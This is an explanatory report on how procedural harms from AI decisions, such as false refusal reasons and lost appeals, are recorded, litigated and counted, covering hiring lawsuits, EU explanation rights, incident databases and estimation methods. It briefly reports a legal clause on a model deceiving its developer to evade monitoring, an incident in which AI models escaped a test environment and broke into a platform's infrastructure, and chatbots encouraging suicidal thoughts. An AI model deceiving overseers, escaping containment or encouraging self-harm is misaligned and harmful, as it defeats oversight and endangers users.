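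But it doesn't help anyone estimate how many other employers have similar software, because few rejected applicants reapply with a different date of birth. Adding up cases doesn't help either, because they vary so much in size. Stewart's list has one entry for Robodebt, an Australian scheme that unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, and one for the false facial-recognition match of a single man in Louisiana.

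### A right to test the system

The iTutorGroup applicant in effect ran a paired test on her own application. Stewart proposes a legal right to such tests and calls it counterfactual interrogation.

After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the system. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her application and see how each scored, but she couldn't see the model's internal workings or training data. The organisation would have to use the version of the model that made the original decision. If it hadn't kept that version, the presumption would be in her favour.

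Stewart invents the example of Maria, a 58-year-old engineer who scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. She would have grounds for appeal if a change that ought to be irrelevant reversed the result or moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points. The organisation would then have to justify the difference, which it might be able to do.

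Companies can already tell people what would have changed a decision, but this proposal would let the applicant, rather than the company, choose which facts to test. Someone refused by the invented lender for a short employment history could lengthen that history in the test copy and find that she was still refused. If she then reduced her debt and was approved, those two queries would cast serious doubt on the reason given in the letter.

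The obvious objection is that people would use the tests to game the system. Stewart answers that 50 queries are far too few to reconstruct a complex model, and that testers have checked for housing discrimination since 1968 without the predicted abuse. This is only partly convincing, because applicants can exploit what a test reveals without reconstructing the model. Maria also raises her score to 0.69 by replacing the names of two older technologies on her résumé with newer ones, and an applicant who has never worked with the newer technologies could make the same change. A housing tester who finds that an estate agent treats Black buyers worse learns nothing so easy to exploit. For systems that detect fraud, Stewart would allow testing only through intermediaries such as licensed representatives.

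False alarms may be a bigger problem. The paper estimates that about 40% of changes would trigger a review at a threshold of 10 percentile points, and about 8% at 20. Even at 20 points, someone who used all 50 queries could expect about four triggers, so most determined applicants would find grounds for appeal. Some triggers would reveal real faults, but the rest would waste reviewers' time. Stewart accepts that the thresholds need to be properly calibrated before anyone adopts them.

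Operators could cheat too, by making the test copy behave better than the live system. Stewart compares this to emissions fraud and suggests unannounced audits. Some applicants may also not use the right, because they have to guess which facts to change. A standard set of 10 to 15 tests, which the organisation would run automatically on request, would help people who don't know where to start.

### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

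One pending American case is almost entirely about process. On January 20, 2026, job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed a class action against Eightfold AI, whose software large employers use to assess candidates. Their claims don't depend on showing that any employer should have hired them.

The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold secretly compiled dossiers on applicants and scored their likelihood of success from 0 to 5, according to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) lists social media profiles, location data and online activity among the alleged sources. The plaintiffs argue that these dossiers are consumer reports, like background checks, and are therefore covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) and a similar California law.

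Outten & Golden, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, alleges on its page *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* that applicants never got notice that a report existed, access to it, or a chance to dispute errors before an employer used it. Kistler told the New York Times, "They're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues" (quoted in the National Law Review).

Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform uses data that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide. In April it asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In its July reply, the company added that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).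 *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the legal question as open in October. The allegations therefore describe how such a failure could work but do not prove that it happened.

Anyone counting these alleged failures would first have to settle which standard applied, and the lawyers disagree about that. TechSpot's *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in 2024 that scores used in hiring are likely to be consumer reports, but later rescinded it. TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) objects that the plaintiffs are stretching a decades-old law and that legislators should decide the matter.

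The FCRA already covers reports used for hiring, and Eightfold accepts that it applies to reporting agencies whatever technology they use, so the law's age is a weak objection. Eightfold's better argument is that it isn't a reporting agency. Much may therefore depend on where the data came from. A company that only ranks the résumés applicants send in looks like a software supplier, but gathering information about them elsewhere would make it look much more like a background-check firm.

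If the plaintiffs are right about the law, they don't have to prove bias. The FCRA allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, or $1 million to $10 million for every 10,000 people with one violation each. But the case has moved from a California state court to a federal one, where *TransUnion* requires every class member to show a concrete harm before recovering damages. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) reports that California's appeal courts disagree about whether people suing under the FCRA need to show a concrete harm at all, so whether a missing notice supports a claim could depend on which court hears it.

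### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is also about hiring software, but its claims are based on results. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, and other applicants have since joined him. They allege that its screening tools disproportionately rejected people because of race, age or disability. Their main legal theory is disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. In an earlier ruling, the court found it plausible that Workday acted as an "agent" of the employers that used its tools (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

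On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin let most of the disputed claims against Workday continue, in an order described in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026). Claims under California's employment discrimination law can go ahead, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. One woman's claim that such tools can treat signs like medical leave as evidence of illness can also go ahead. The judge dismissed another plaintiff's claim that she was discriminated against as an Asian American, because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it. The order decided which claims can continue and did not find that Workday's tools discriminate.

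The two lawsuits need very different evidence. The Eightfold plaintiffs could prove a good deal from a single applicant's file, by showing what data it contained and what notices went out, and unbiased scores would not defeat their claims. The Workday plaintiffs have to compare outcomes for large groups, which no rejected applicant can do from her own emails. If Workday's tools rejected every group at the same rate, the disparate impact claims would probably fail, even if no applicant had ever known that software was screening her.

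### European rights to an explanation

In the European Union, people can demand an explanation of some automated decisions without arguing that the result was wrong. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit too poor. The GDPR entitles people in that position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

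The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. It may be enough to explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company says the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

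The hypothetical lender's false letters would clearly fail this standard. But the customer gets an explanation with no way to test it, and the company chooses which changes to describe. Stewart codes the case as one with full access to evidence, which seems generous because a judge may be the only outsider who sees the details.

The GDPR right also has a gap, because it covers only decisions made solely by automated means. The Court narrowed the gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which treats a credit score as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further by covering decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, even if a human makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful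 to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 does not give her an appeal.

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these. The proposal would leave Article 86's date unchanged but postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so it would be unclear whether anyone could use the right before those rules apply. It would also postpone the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case, and people who don't know that are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

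## What incident databases and reporting laws record

Many counts of AI harm come from incident databases, which collect events from news reports, legal documents and public submissions. An event gets into a database only if somebody reports it and it fits the database's definition of an incident. The hypothetical lender's 10,000 false letters fit more of the official definitions than one might expect, but they would probably still go unrecorded because the applicants don't know about the fault and the lender has little reason to look for it.

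### Three definitions of an incident

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions that governments and databases use. Most policy definitions cover only events that have already caused harm, while some databases also accept events that could have caused harm.

Several definitions of an AI incident build on the one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It covers single events, series of events and continuing circumstances in which an AI system's development, normal use or malfunction leads to harm. The harm can be an injury to health, a disruption of critical infrastructure, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It can also be a violation of human rights, or a "breach of obligations under the applicable law" that protects fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights.

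Under the rights clause, the breach is itself the harm, so nobody has to show that an applicant lost money or would have got the loan. US credit rules require lenders to give accurate reasons for a denial, partly to expose discrimination, so one can reasonably argue that a false reason breaches an obligation meant to protect a fundamental right. A lender could reply that the rule is ordinary consumer protection. The clause would not cover a lender that broke its own promise to review close cases, or a shopping site that hid why it ranked products as it did, unless a law protecting fundamental rights required the review or the explanation.

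The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. Because the harm need only be "alleged", a submitter doesn't need proof. An editor who thinks a false letter hurts nobody until the recipient acts on it could still accept the letters as "near harm". But the definition doesn't specify what counts as harm, so an editor who looks for injuries and lost money would reject the letters.

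The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository has the most restrictive definition of the three. It defines an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and takes the form of a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". A lender that sends false letters for years has not caused a sudden event. The letters also aren't public until a journalist, regulator or whistle-blower exposes them, so a fault that stays secret can't be an incident. The repository also collects what it calls "issues", and it might include the letters as an issue once they are exposed.

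### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced AI models. Their reporting duties would not cover the letters even if such a developer had sent them. According to Sidhu and colleagues, SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
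- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York adopted the same definition of an incident in the final version of its act. An earlier version had tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

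Under the deception clause, a model that deceives its developer can trigger a report before anybody gets hurt. Deceiving 10,000 loan applicants with false refusal letters would not, because the letters don't make a catastrophe more likely. That limit is sensible for a law about catastrophes, but it means that reports under these two laws can't be used to estimate procedural harm.

### The EU's rights clause

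The EU AI Act defines only a "serious incident", and requires reports only of those. One kind, in Article 3(49)(c), is "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The others are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment.

The false letters could plausibly fall under the rights clause. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, and the GDPR puts that protection into practice. A European lender would breach an obligation each time it gave false reasons to someone who used their GDPR right to an explanation.

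Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as credit-scoring software, to report a serious incident once it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 if somebody has died. The limit is 2 days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or breaches people's rights across several member states.

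The scope of the rights clause depends on the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The Commission does not seem to have published a final version, so the details may change. The Act attaches the word "serious" to the other kinds of harm but not to infringements of rights, and the draft in effect adds it. Companies would report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The Commission reasons that authorities would otherwise receive reports that call for no action.

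The draft gives no number for "large scale". Ten thousand false letters might well qualify, but a city's benefits chatbot that gave worse answers to 200 Spanish speakers probably wouldn't.

Its test for causation is easier to meet. A fault is a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened in that form without it. If the infringement is the harm, a false reason meets this test even when an honest letter would have contained the same refusal. A court applying England's no-difference test would probably excuse the false reason.

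The examples are less encouraging. Nearly all the reportable infringements in the draft are biased results:

- a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender;
- a credit model that rejects people from certain neighbourhoods;
- an electricity system that repeatedly cuts power to low-income areas;
- a biometric system that often misidentifies people from some ethnic backgrounds.

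None of the examples involves a missing notice, a false reason for a decision or an appeal that nobody reads. The closest to a procedural failure is a tool that infers hereditary conditions from people's pharmacy purchases without their consent, but it also raises their insurance premiums.

This is odd because the official case for the Act is partly procedural. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, so it is hard to judge whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in a job or benefits application. If so, companies that follow the examples and wait for visible bias will miss some of the cases that worried the Commission.

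### Planned faults and unseen letters

A deliberate fault might escape reporting more easily than an accidental one. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, which would cover a bug that made the lender's software pick the wrong reasons. But if the lender had designed the software to give whichever reason applicants were least likely to dispute, it could argue that the system was working as planned and that there was nothing to report. The draft isn't consistent on this point, since a credit model that rejects people by postcode may also be working as its designers intended.

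The draft also leaves out harms caused by users' unexpected mistakes. If a clerk copied the wrong reason from the screen, the lender might not have to report the error, even though the applicant would receive the same false letter.

Many banks and other financial firms already report major computer failures under a separate EU law. The draft would therefore have them report, under the AI Act, only incidents covered by the definition's clause on infringements of fundamental rights.

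Even if the letters qualify, someone has to find them, and a company that sells a scoring system to lenders may never see a refusal letter. A lender that identifies a serious incident must tell the supplier immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours. But the lender would first have to compare its letters with the reasons in its records, and the reporting duty does not specifically prompt it to do so.

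Any reports would also be hard to study. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that such reports go to the authorities, not the public.

The duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026, according to the law firm Hunton's note *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, reports that the EU has since delayed the Act's deadline for high-risk systems by sixteen months, which would move it to December 2027. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so a supplier of credit-scoring software probably won't have to report anything under it before then.

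A separate reporting duty covers the most powerful general-purpose models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that the Act required a report of this incident but may not require one for similar incidents in future. If such break-ins may go unreported, the law is unlikely to be a reliable source of information on inaccurate letters.

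### Labels for procedural harm

Databases also sort incidents by the kind of harm. A widely used scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* includes differential treatment and violations of human and civil rights among its categories. The scheme also distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. The lender's letters would probably count as intangible harm that has occurred, so a researcher who counted only tangible harm would leave them out.

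AIAAIC's scheme is more detailed. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) divides harms into nine types and 69 specific harms. The table matches some procedural failures with the closest labels in the paper's version.

| Failure | Closest label | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A lender gives a false reason for a refusal | Autonomy or agency loss | Good, because the definition includes losing the ability to make informed decisions |
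| A benefits chatbot gives worse answers in Spanish | Discrimination | Good, because the definition includes inadequate treatment based on language |
| A company offers no appeal | Loss of right to due process | Poor, because the definition covers only "the administration of justice" |
| A company gives no reasons at all | Loss of right to information | Poor, because the definition covers only information held by public bodies |
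| A chatbot hides that it is promoting a product | Coercion or manipulation | Partial, because this is a psychological harm with effects such as addiction or distress |

The scheme can therefore record a good deal of procedural harm, but under several headings, so someone who searched only for "due process" would miss the false letters. Annotators can mark a harm as "actual" only if the sources explicitly state that it occurred. If a news story about a biased hiring tool doesn't mention that applicants had no appeal, the data won't include the missing appeal as an actual harm.

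It isn't clear how many entries carry labels like these. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes CSET's scheme, another that classifies technical failures, and a third from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the full database. According to the AI Incident Database, software assigned the MIT labels. A total for any label would therefore partly reflect which entries people or software had labelled.

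### What 1,331 incidents involving children contain

The most useful label counts come from Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, who labelled 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. They gave each incident up to two labels, one for harm to an individual child and one for harm to a wider population. These are some of the main categories:

| Kind of harm | Individual child | Wider population |
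|---|---|---|
| Representation, dignity or toxic content | 475 | 476 |
| Psychological | 409 | no such category |
| Autonomy | 135 | 82 |
| Physical | 85 | 298 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 2 | 147 |

The 147 incidents under human rights can't be read as a count of procedural harms, because some involve obvious outcome harms too. In one, a weapons detector at a school in the Baltimore area flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The researchers labelled the wider harm as an erosion of due process. The autonomy label doesn't measure steering either, since it covers a chatbot that suggested to a teenager that he kill his parents.

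No incident had the label for exclusion, eroded service quality or unfair distribution of capability, which roughly means that a system works worse for some groups than for others. Paired tests are used to find similar harms. Children surely get worse service from some AI systems, so the zeros reflect what people report more than what happens.

Allowing only one label for each level also hides procedural faults. If a school system wrongly accused a child of truancy and offered no appeal, the label could record the accusation but not the missing appeal. The labels are also only fairly reliable. When two people independently labelled 150 incidents, their agreement on the kind of harm was 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80.

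### Sudden events and slow ones

News coverage heavily influences these databases. Jiao and colleagues took 1,143 of their incidents (86%) from the OECD's incident monitor, which gathers news stories. Allmendinger and colleagues combined three databases and identified 9,001 incidents since 2016, 6,129 of them (68%) from the same monitor.

Jiao and colleagues argue that such sources favour acute and alarming events that have legal consequences. They think harms such as dependence on a chatbot or gradual persuasion are under-counted because these rarely produce a single event to report. The same reasoning applies to a false letter, since there is no accident or injured person for a journalist to report on.

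The argument is persuasive, but the study doesn't test it. The researchers had no independent measure of how often each harm occurs, so they couldn't calculate how many cases the databases miss. They also defined an incident as a discrete event or episode that became public, which excludes many slow harms. The study still included some, such as addiction or compulsive use, which was the most common psychological harm, with 79 incidents.

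Slow harms seem to enter the data mainly when they end in a sudden event. In one incident, a 14-year-old boy formed a relationship with a chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. The researchers recorded the individual harm as loss of life. If he had stopped using the chatbot before anyone noticed, there would probably be no record of those months.

Reviews of randomly selected case files, such as those done for US food benefits, find faults that news-based databases would miss. A newspaper would probably not cover a correct refusal just because the letter arrived late.

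### Who could report the rest

Sidhu and colleagues think that detecting harms spread thinly over many people may depend entirely on reports by the people affected. They cite research on cloud services for generative AI, in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. This is good evidence that automated monitoring isn't enough, but weaker evidence that affected people can report what it misses. Customers of a cloud service usually know when it stops working, whereas a loan applicant given a plausible but false reason for a decision has no similar sign that something is wrong.

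Companies don't supply the missing records either. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents with the US securities filings of the companies that supplied or used the AI systems. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed before the incident or in its next filing.

The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. This gap exists because US law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors. A false letter harms the applicant immediately but affects shareholders only if a regulator or a lawyer finds out.

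### Should the definition stay narrow?

The best argument for a narrow definition is workload. If each false letter were a separate incident, one lender would have to file 10,000 reports, more than all the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues found in three databases over more than ten years. A regulator could easily miss a report about a faulty medical device among them. Filing one report for all the letters would avoid this, but 10,000 misled applicants would then count the same as the incident involving one student with a bag of chips. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open question.

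Accepting false letters would also make a database's totals harder to compare over time, because they would rise even if AI systems hadn't become any worse. A company that has 15 days to report also needs to know what counts. Under a vague duty, cautious companies would report everything and less scrupulous ones would decide that nothing qualified.

People who favour wider reporting, including some researchers whom Sidhu and colleagues cite, argue that harms can look insignificant individually but be severe in total. They want companies to report all incidents, and some would include near misses. They are right about the harms, but reporting each event is a poor way to find them, because someone has to notice the event first.

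Reporting patterns separately from incidents would avoid most of these drawbacks. For instance, the lender could check a random sample of its refusals once a year and tell its regulator what share had a false reason, a missing notice or an unanswered appeal. The regulator would get one report instead of thousands, and the definition of an incident would stay the same. A standard form could list the faults to look for, which would give companies more certainty than a general duty to report infringements of rights.

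US states already review samples of food-benefit refusals, and Medicare Advantage insurers have to publish their refusal and appeal rates. A similar approach to procedural harms from AI would require someone to pull the files and check them, and it would work badly for steering, which few laws cover.

Jiao and colleagues prefer adding details about children to existing reporting schemes over creating a parallel duty. That would work for events that companies already report, but it wouldn't help with the lender's letters, because nobody files a report about them.

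Another approach is to accept almost any report and sort it on arrival. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, built a reporting system that takes flaws as well as incidents. A flaw can be any condition that allows an AI system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, even if it has not yet harmed anyone. The first questions classify the report, later ones appear only if relevant, and the reporter can send the result to several companies and databases at once.

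An employee who noticed that the lender's letters didn't match its records could use a system like FLARE-AI without having to decide whether the fault was an incident. Anonymity would matter a good deal to that employee. FLARE-AI allows it, but only 3 of the 12 existing reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared do. FLARE-AI would do little for the applicants, though. The researchers designed it mainly around general-purpose AI, with advice from developers, security specialists and academics, and an applicant who believes the reason in her letter wouldn't know there was anything to report, however simple the form.

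## Turning individual failures into rates and totals

The invented lender refused 40,000 of its 100,000 applicants and gave 10,000 of those refused a false reason. An analyst could count this as one defect, as 10,000 people affected, or as a rate of 25% of refusals. Working out how many people missed out on a loan because of the false reason would take a separate estimate.

### From false letters to lost loans

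Suppose that 5% of refused applicants appeal if they get a true reason, that 40% of those appeals succeed, and that a false reason stops people from appealing at all. Then

lost appeals = 10,000 × 0.05 = 500

lost reversals = 500 × 0.40 = 200.

About 200 people would have got a loan if their letters had been accurate. Nobody can identify them, because they differ from the others only in that they would have appealed and won. As far as anyone can tell, each of the 10,000 people had a 2% chance of being one of the 200.

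The lender could take the 5% appeal rate and the 40% success rate from its own records, since the 30,000 people given true reasons would have filed about 1,500 appeals and won 600. But applying these rates to the people given false reasons assumes that the two groups differ only in their letters. If the software tends to pick a false reason when several factors are nearly tied, the false letters may have gone mostly to borderline applicants, who would win more often.

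The third assumption is the least realistic. Some people will appeal against a false reason and bring evidence about the wrong thing. A more general formula allows for them:

lost reversals = N × (a₁v₁ − a₀v₀),

where N is the number of false letters, a is the share of people who appeal and v is the share of appeals that succeed. The subscript 1 means a true reason and 0 means a false one. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

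| Change | Lost reversals |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Only 1% of properly informed people would appeal | 40 |
| 11.5% would appeal, as in Medicare Advantage in 2024 | 460 |
| 20% of appeals would succeed | 100 |
| 2.5% appeal despite the false reason, and 20% of them win | 150 |
| 8% appeal because the false reason is easy to disprove, and 40% of them win | −120 |

These differences matter much more than chance. If the 2% were exactly right, the number would usually fall between about 170 and 230.

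In the last row, the false letters win applicants 120 extra loans. The lender has still misinformed 10,000 people, so an estimate of lost loans can't replace a count of false letters. The different counts suit different jobs:

| Count | Figure | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | 1 | Deciding what engineers should fix |
| People misinformed | 10,000 | Deciding who needs a corrected letter |
| Share of refusals | 25% | Comparing lenders, or one lender over time |
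| Expected lost appeals | 500 | Working out how many reviewers to hire if appeals reopen |
| Expected lost reversals | about 200 | Estimating how many loans the fault cost |

Dividing by all applications instead of refusals would give 10%, but the lender could lower that figure by attracting more applicants it was sure to approve, without correcting any letters.

### Separating harm from exposure

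Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, offer a method for doing this with public data. They start from the problem that a raw count of incidents mixes three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share recorded.

A count can therefore double because people use AI twice as much, because the systems got worse, or because journalists became more interested. If nobody notices the lender's false reasons, the count is 40,000 × 0.25 × 0, or zero.

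Their method begins with a question in a fixed form: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the risk event to count, and T is the timeframe. For the lender, the question might be "Among applicants that the lender refuses, how many receive a false reason per year?" The first two parts define the exposure, so an analyst can't switch from refusals to applications unnoticed.

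The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. Direct measurement, such as official crash reports.
2. A combination of partial sources.
3. A range supplied by experts.
4. No estimate, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The fourth option stops people from treating missing data as evidence of no harm. Mengesha and colleagues used it for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. They found a few documented cases a year and about 60,000 searches by seven US federal agencies over several years, but no inventory of searches by state and local police, who run most of the searches. They declined to say whether the problem was getting worse.

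The factor of 100 is too generous for percentages, though. Experts who thought that between 1% and 100% of a lender's letters were false would narrowly pass.

The last step compares the trend in exposure with the trend in harm per exposure, which gives four possible trajectories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

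Recorded crashes of self-driving cars in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, so the trajectory is "Mitigating".

The label "Mitigating" can sound too reassuring. If the lender refused 80,000 people next year and sent 16,000 of them false letters, its rate of false letters would fall from 25% to 20%. It would also be labeled "Mitigating", even though it would have misinformed 6,000 more people than the year before. Mengesha and colleagues therefore warn against reading a label without the estimates behind it.

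### Twelve entries and up to 110,025 harms

Their main case study concerns conversations in which US users seek a chatbot's support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers asked how often the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

They had a language model search the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimate how many harms each one covered. It found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. It estimated that the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of those entries concerned individuals, three described safety tests and three were about wider patterns. Two of the entries about wider patterns accounted for nearly all the harms. One reported OpenAI's figures on users who show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other assessed chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm.

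The number of entries rose sixfold, while the number of harms behind them rose at least 5,000-fold. Neither figure is a believable measure of how fast the problem grew. Counting users who show signs of suicidal thoughts also measures exposure more than harm, since the chatbot may have answered them well. Even 10,014 may therefore not be the firm minimum the method is meant to give.

The OECD's incident monitor had the opposite problem. It listed 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. A single database entry can represent a small part of one case or tens of thousands of conversations.

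Mengesha and colleagues combined several partial sources to make their own estimate. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They multiplied that share by the estimated number of US users of all chatbots and by the rate of undesired responses in OpenAI's tests.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
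| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Total harm rose but harm per conversation fell, so this case is also "Mitigating". To allow for error, the researchers ran a simulation in which each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%, and left 31.6% unclassified.

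The fall in harm per conversation comes from OpenAI's test results, not from separate evidence. The 60% for 2024 is the failure rate inferred from those tests, applied to every relevant conversation that year. The tests used "challenging" conversations, so ordinary ones probably went better and the totals are probably too high. The estimate is still better than anything based on 12 database entries, because a reader can see each assumption and replace it.

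Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a bias that stays the same in both periods cancels out. That works if a database always captures, say, 1% of cases, but not for the lender's complaints, which can fall as the number of false letters rises. An outsider with only the complaint figures should decline to give an estimate.

### A question for each kind of failure

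The question form can be adapted to the three main kinds of procedural failure:

- Unequal service: Among benefits questions that people ask a city's chatbot in Spanish, how many get an answer that omits a deadline or document included in the English answer, per month?
- Steering: Among recommendations that a shopping assistant makes when a seller has paid for promotion, how many put that seller's product first without disclosing the payment, per month?
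- Lost appeals: Among refused applicants that have a right to appeal, how many receive a false reason or no instructions for appealing, per year?

An auditor could answer the first by sampling Spanish questions from the chatbot's logs, translating them, and asking each version several times. Sampling real questions would show how often users encounter the problem, which a paired test with invented questions can't show.

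The steering question counts a hidden payment even if the customer would have chosen the same product anyway. It doesn't cover steering that nobody paid for, such as a shopping agent's preference for the top row of a page, so that kind of steering needs a separate question.

An analyst can answer the third question by counting false or incomplete letters, without knowing how many appeals people would have won. No record contains the number of appeals they would have won, so an analyst would have to estimate it, as with the 200 lost loans.

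### Does adding up small harms make a large one?

Most of the 10,000 applicants lost little. Some wasted an afternoon, and many never thought about the letter again. It isn't obvious that 10,000 slight harms amount to something serious.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argues against dismissing slight harms with an example that *Harrassment, Racism, & "Harmless Torturers"* (Sanchez 2014) quotes. A thousand torturers used to inflict severe pain on one victim each. Now each torturer presses a button that turns up the instruments attached to all thousand victims by one step. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. If imperceptible effects didn't matter, no torturer would be doing anything wrong.

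Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raised the same question about the disasters at Chernobyl and Bhopal. Besides the deaths and illnesses, many people suffered allegedly imperceptible but slightly harmful effects. Shrader-Frechette agreed with Parfit that such effects should count.

In the book, Parfit also argued that we must sometimes judge an act by what a whole group does together. He changed his mind in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), writing that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the group's effects. This matters for deciding whether an individual torturer acts wrongly, but much less for a tally of harms, which can record the victims' pain without dividing up the blame.

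But the torturers are a poor match for the lender. The torturers' thousand small contributions fall on the same people, who end up in agony, whereas the false letters went to 10,000 different people, none of whom bears the combined harm. Parfit's example is a much better argument for adding up small harms to *one* person than for adding them up across many people.

Expected losses are a stronger argument for a total in the lender's case. A regulator who dismissed each applicant's 2% chance of losing a loan as negligible would also be dismissing all 200 lost loans, and a lost loan isn't a slight harm. On this view, the total counts substantial harms to unidentified people rather than adding up many tiny harms.

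### Limits on adding up

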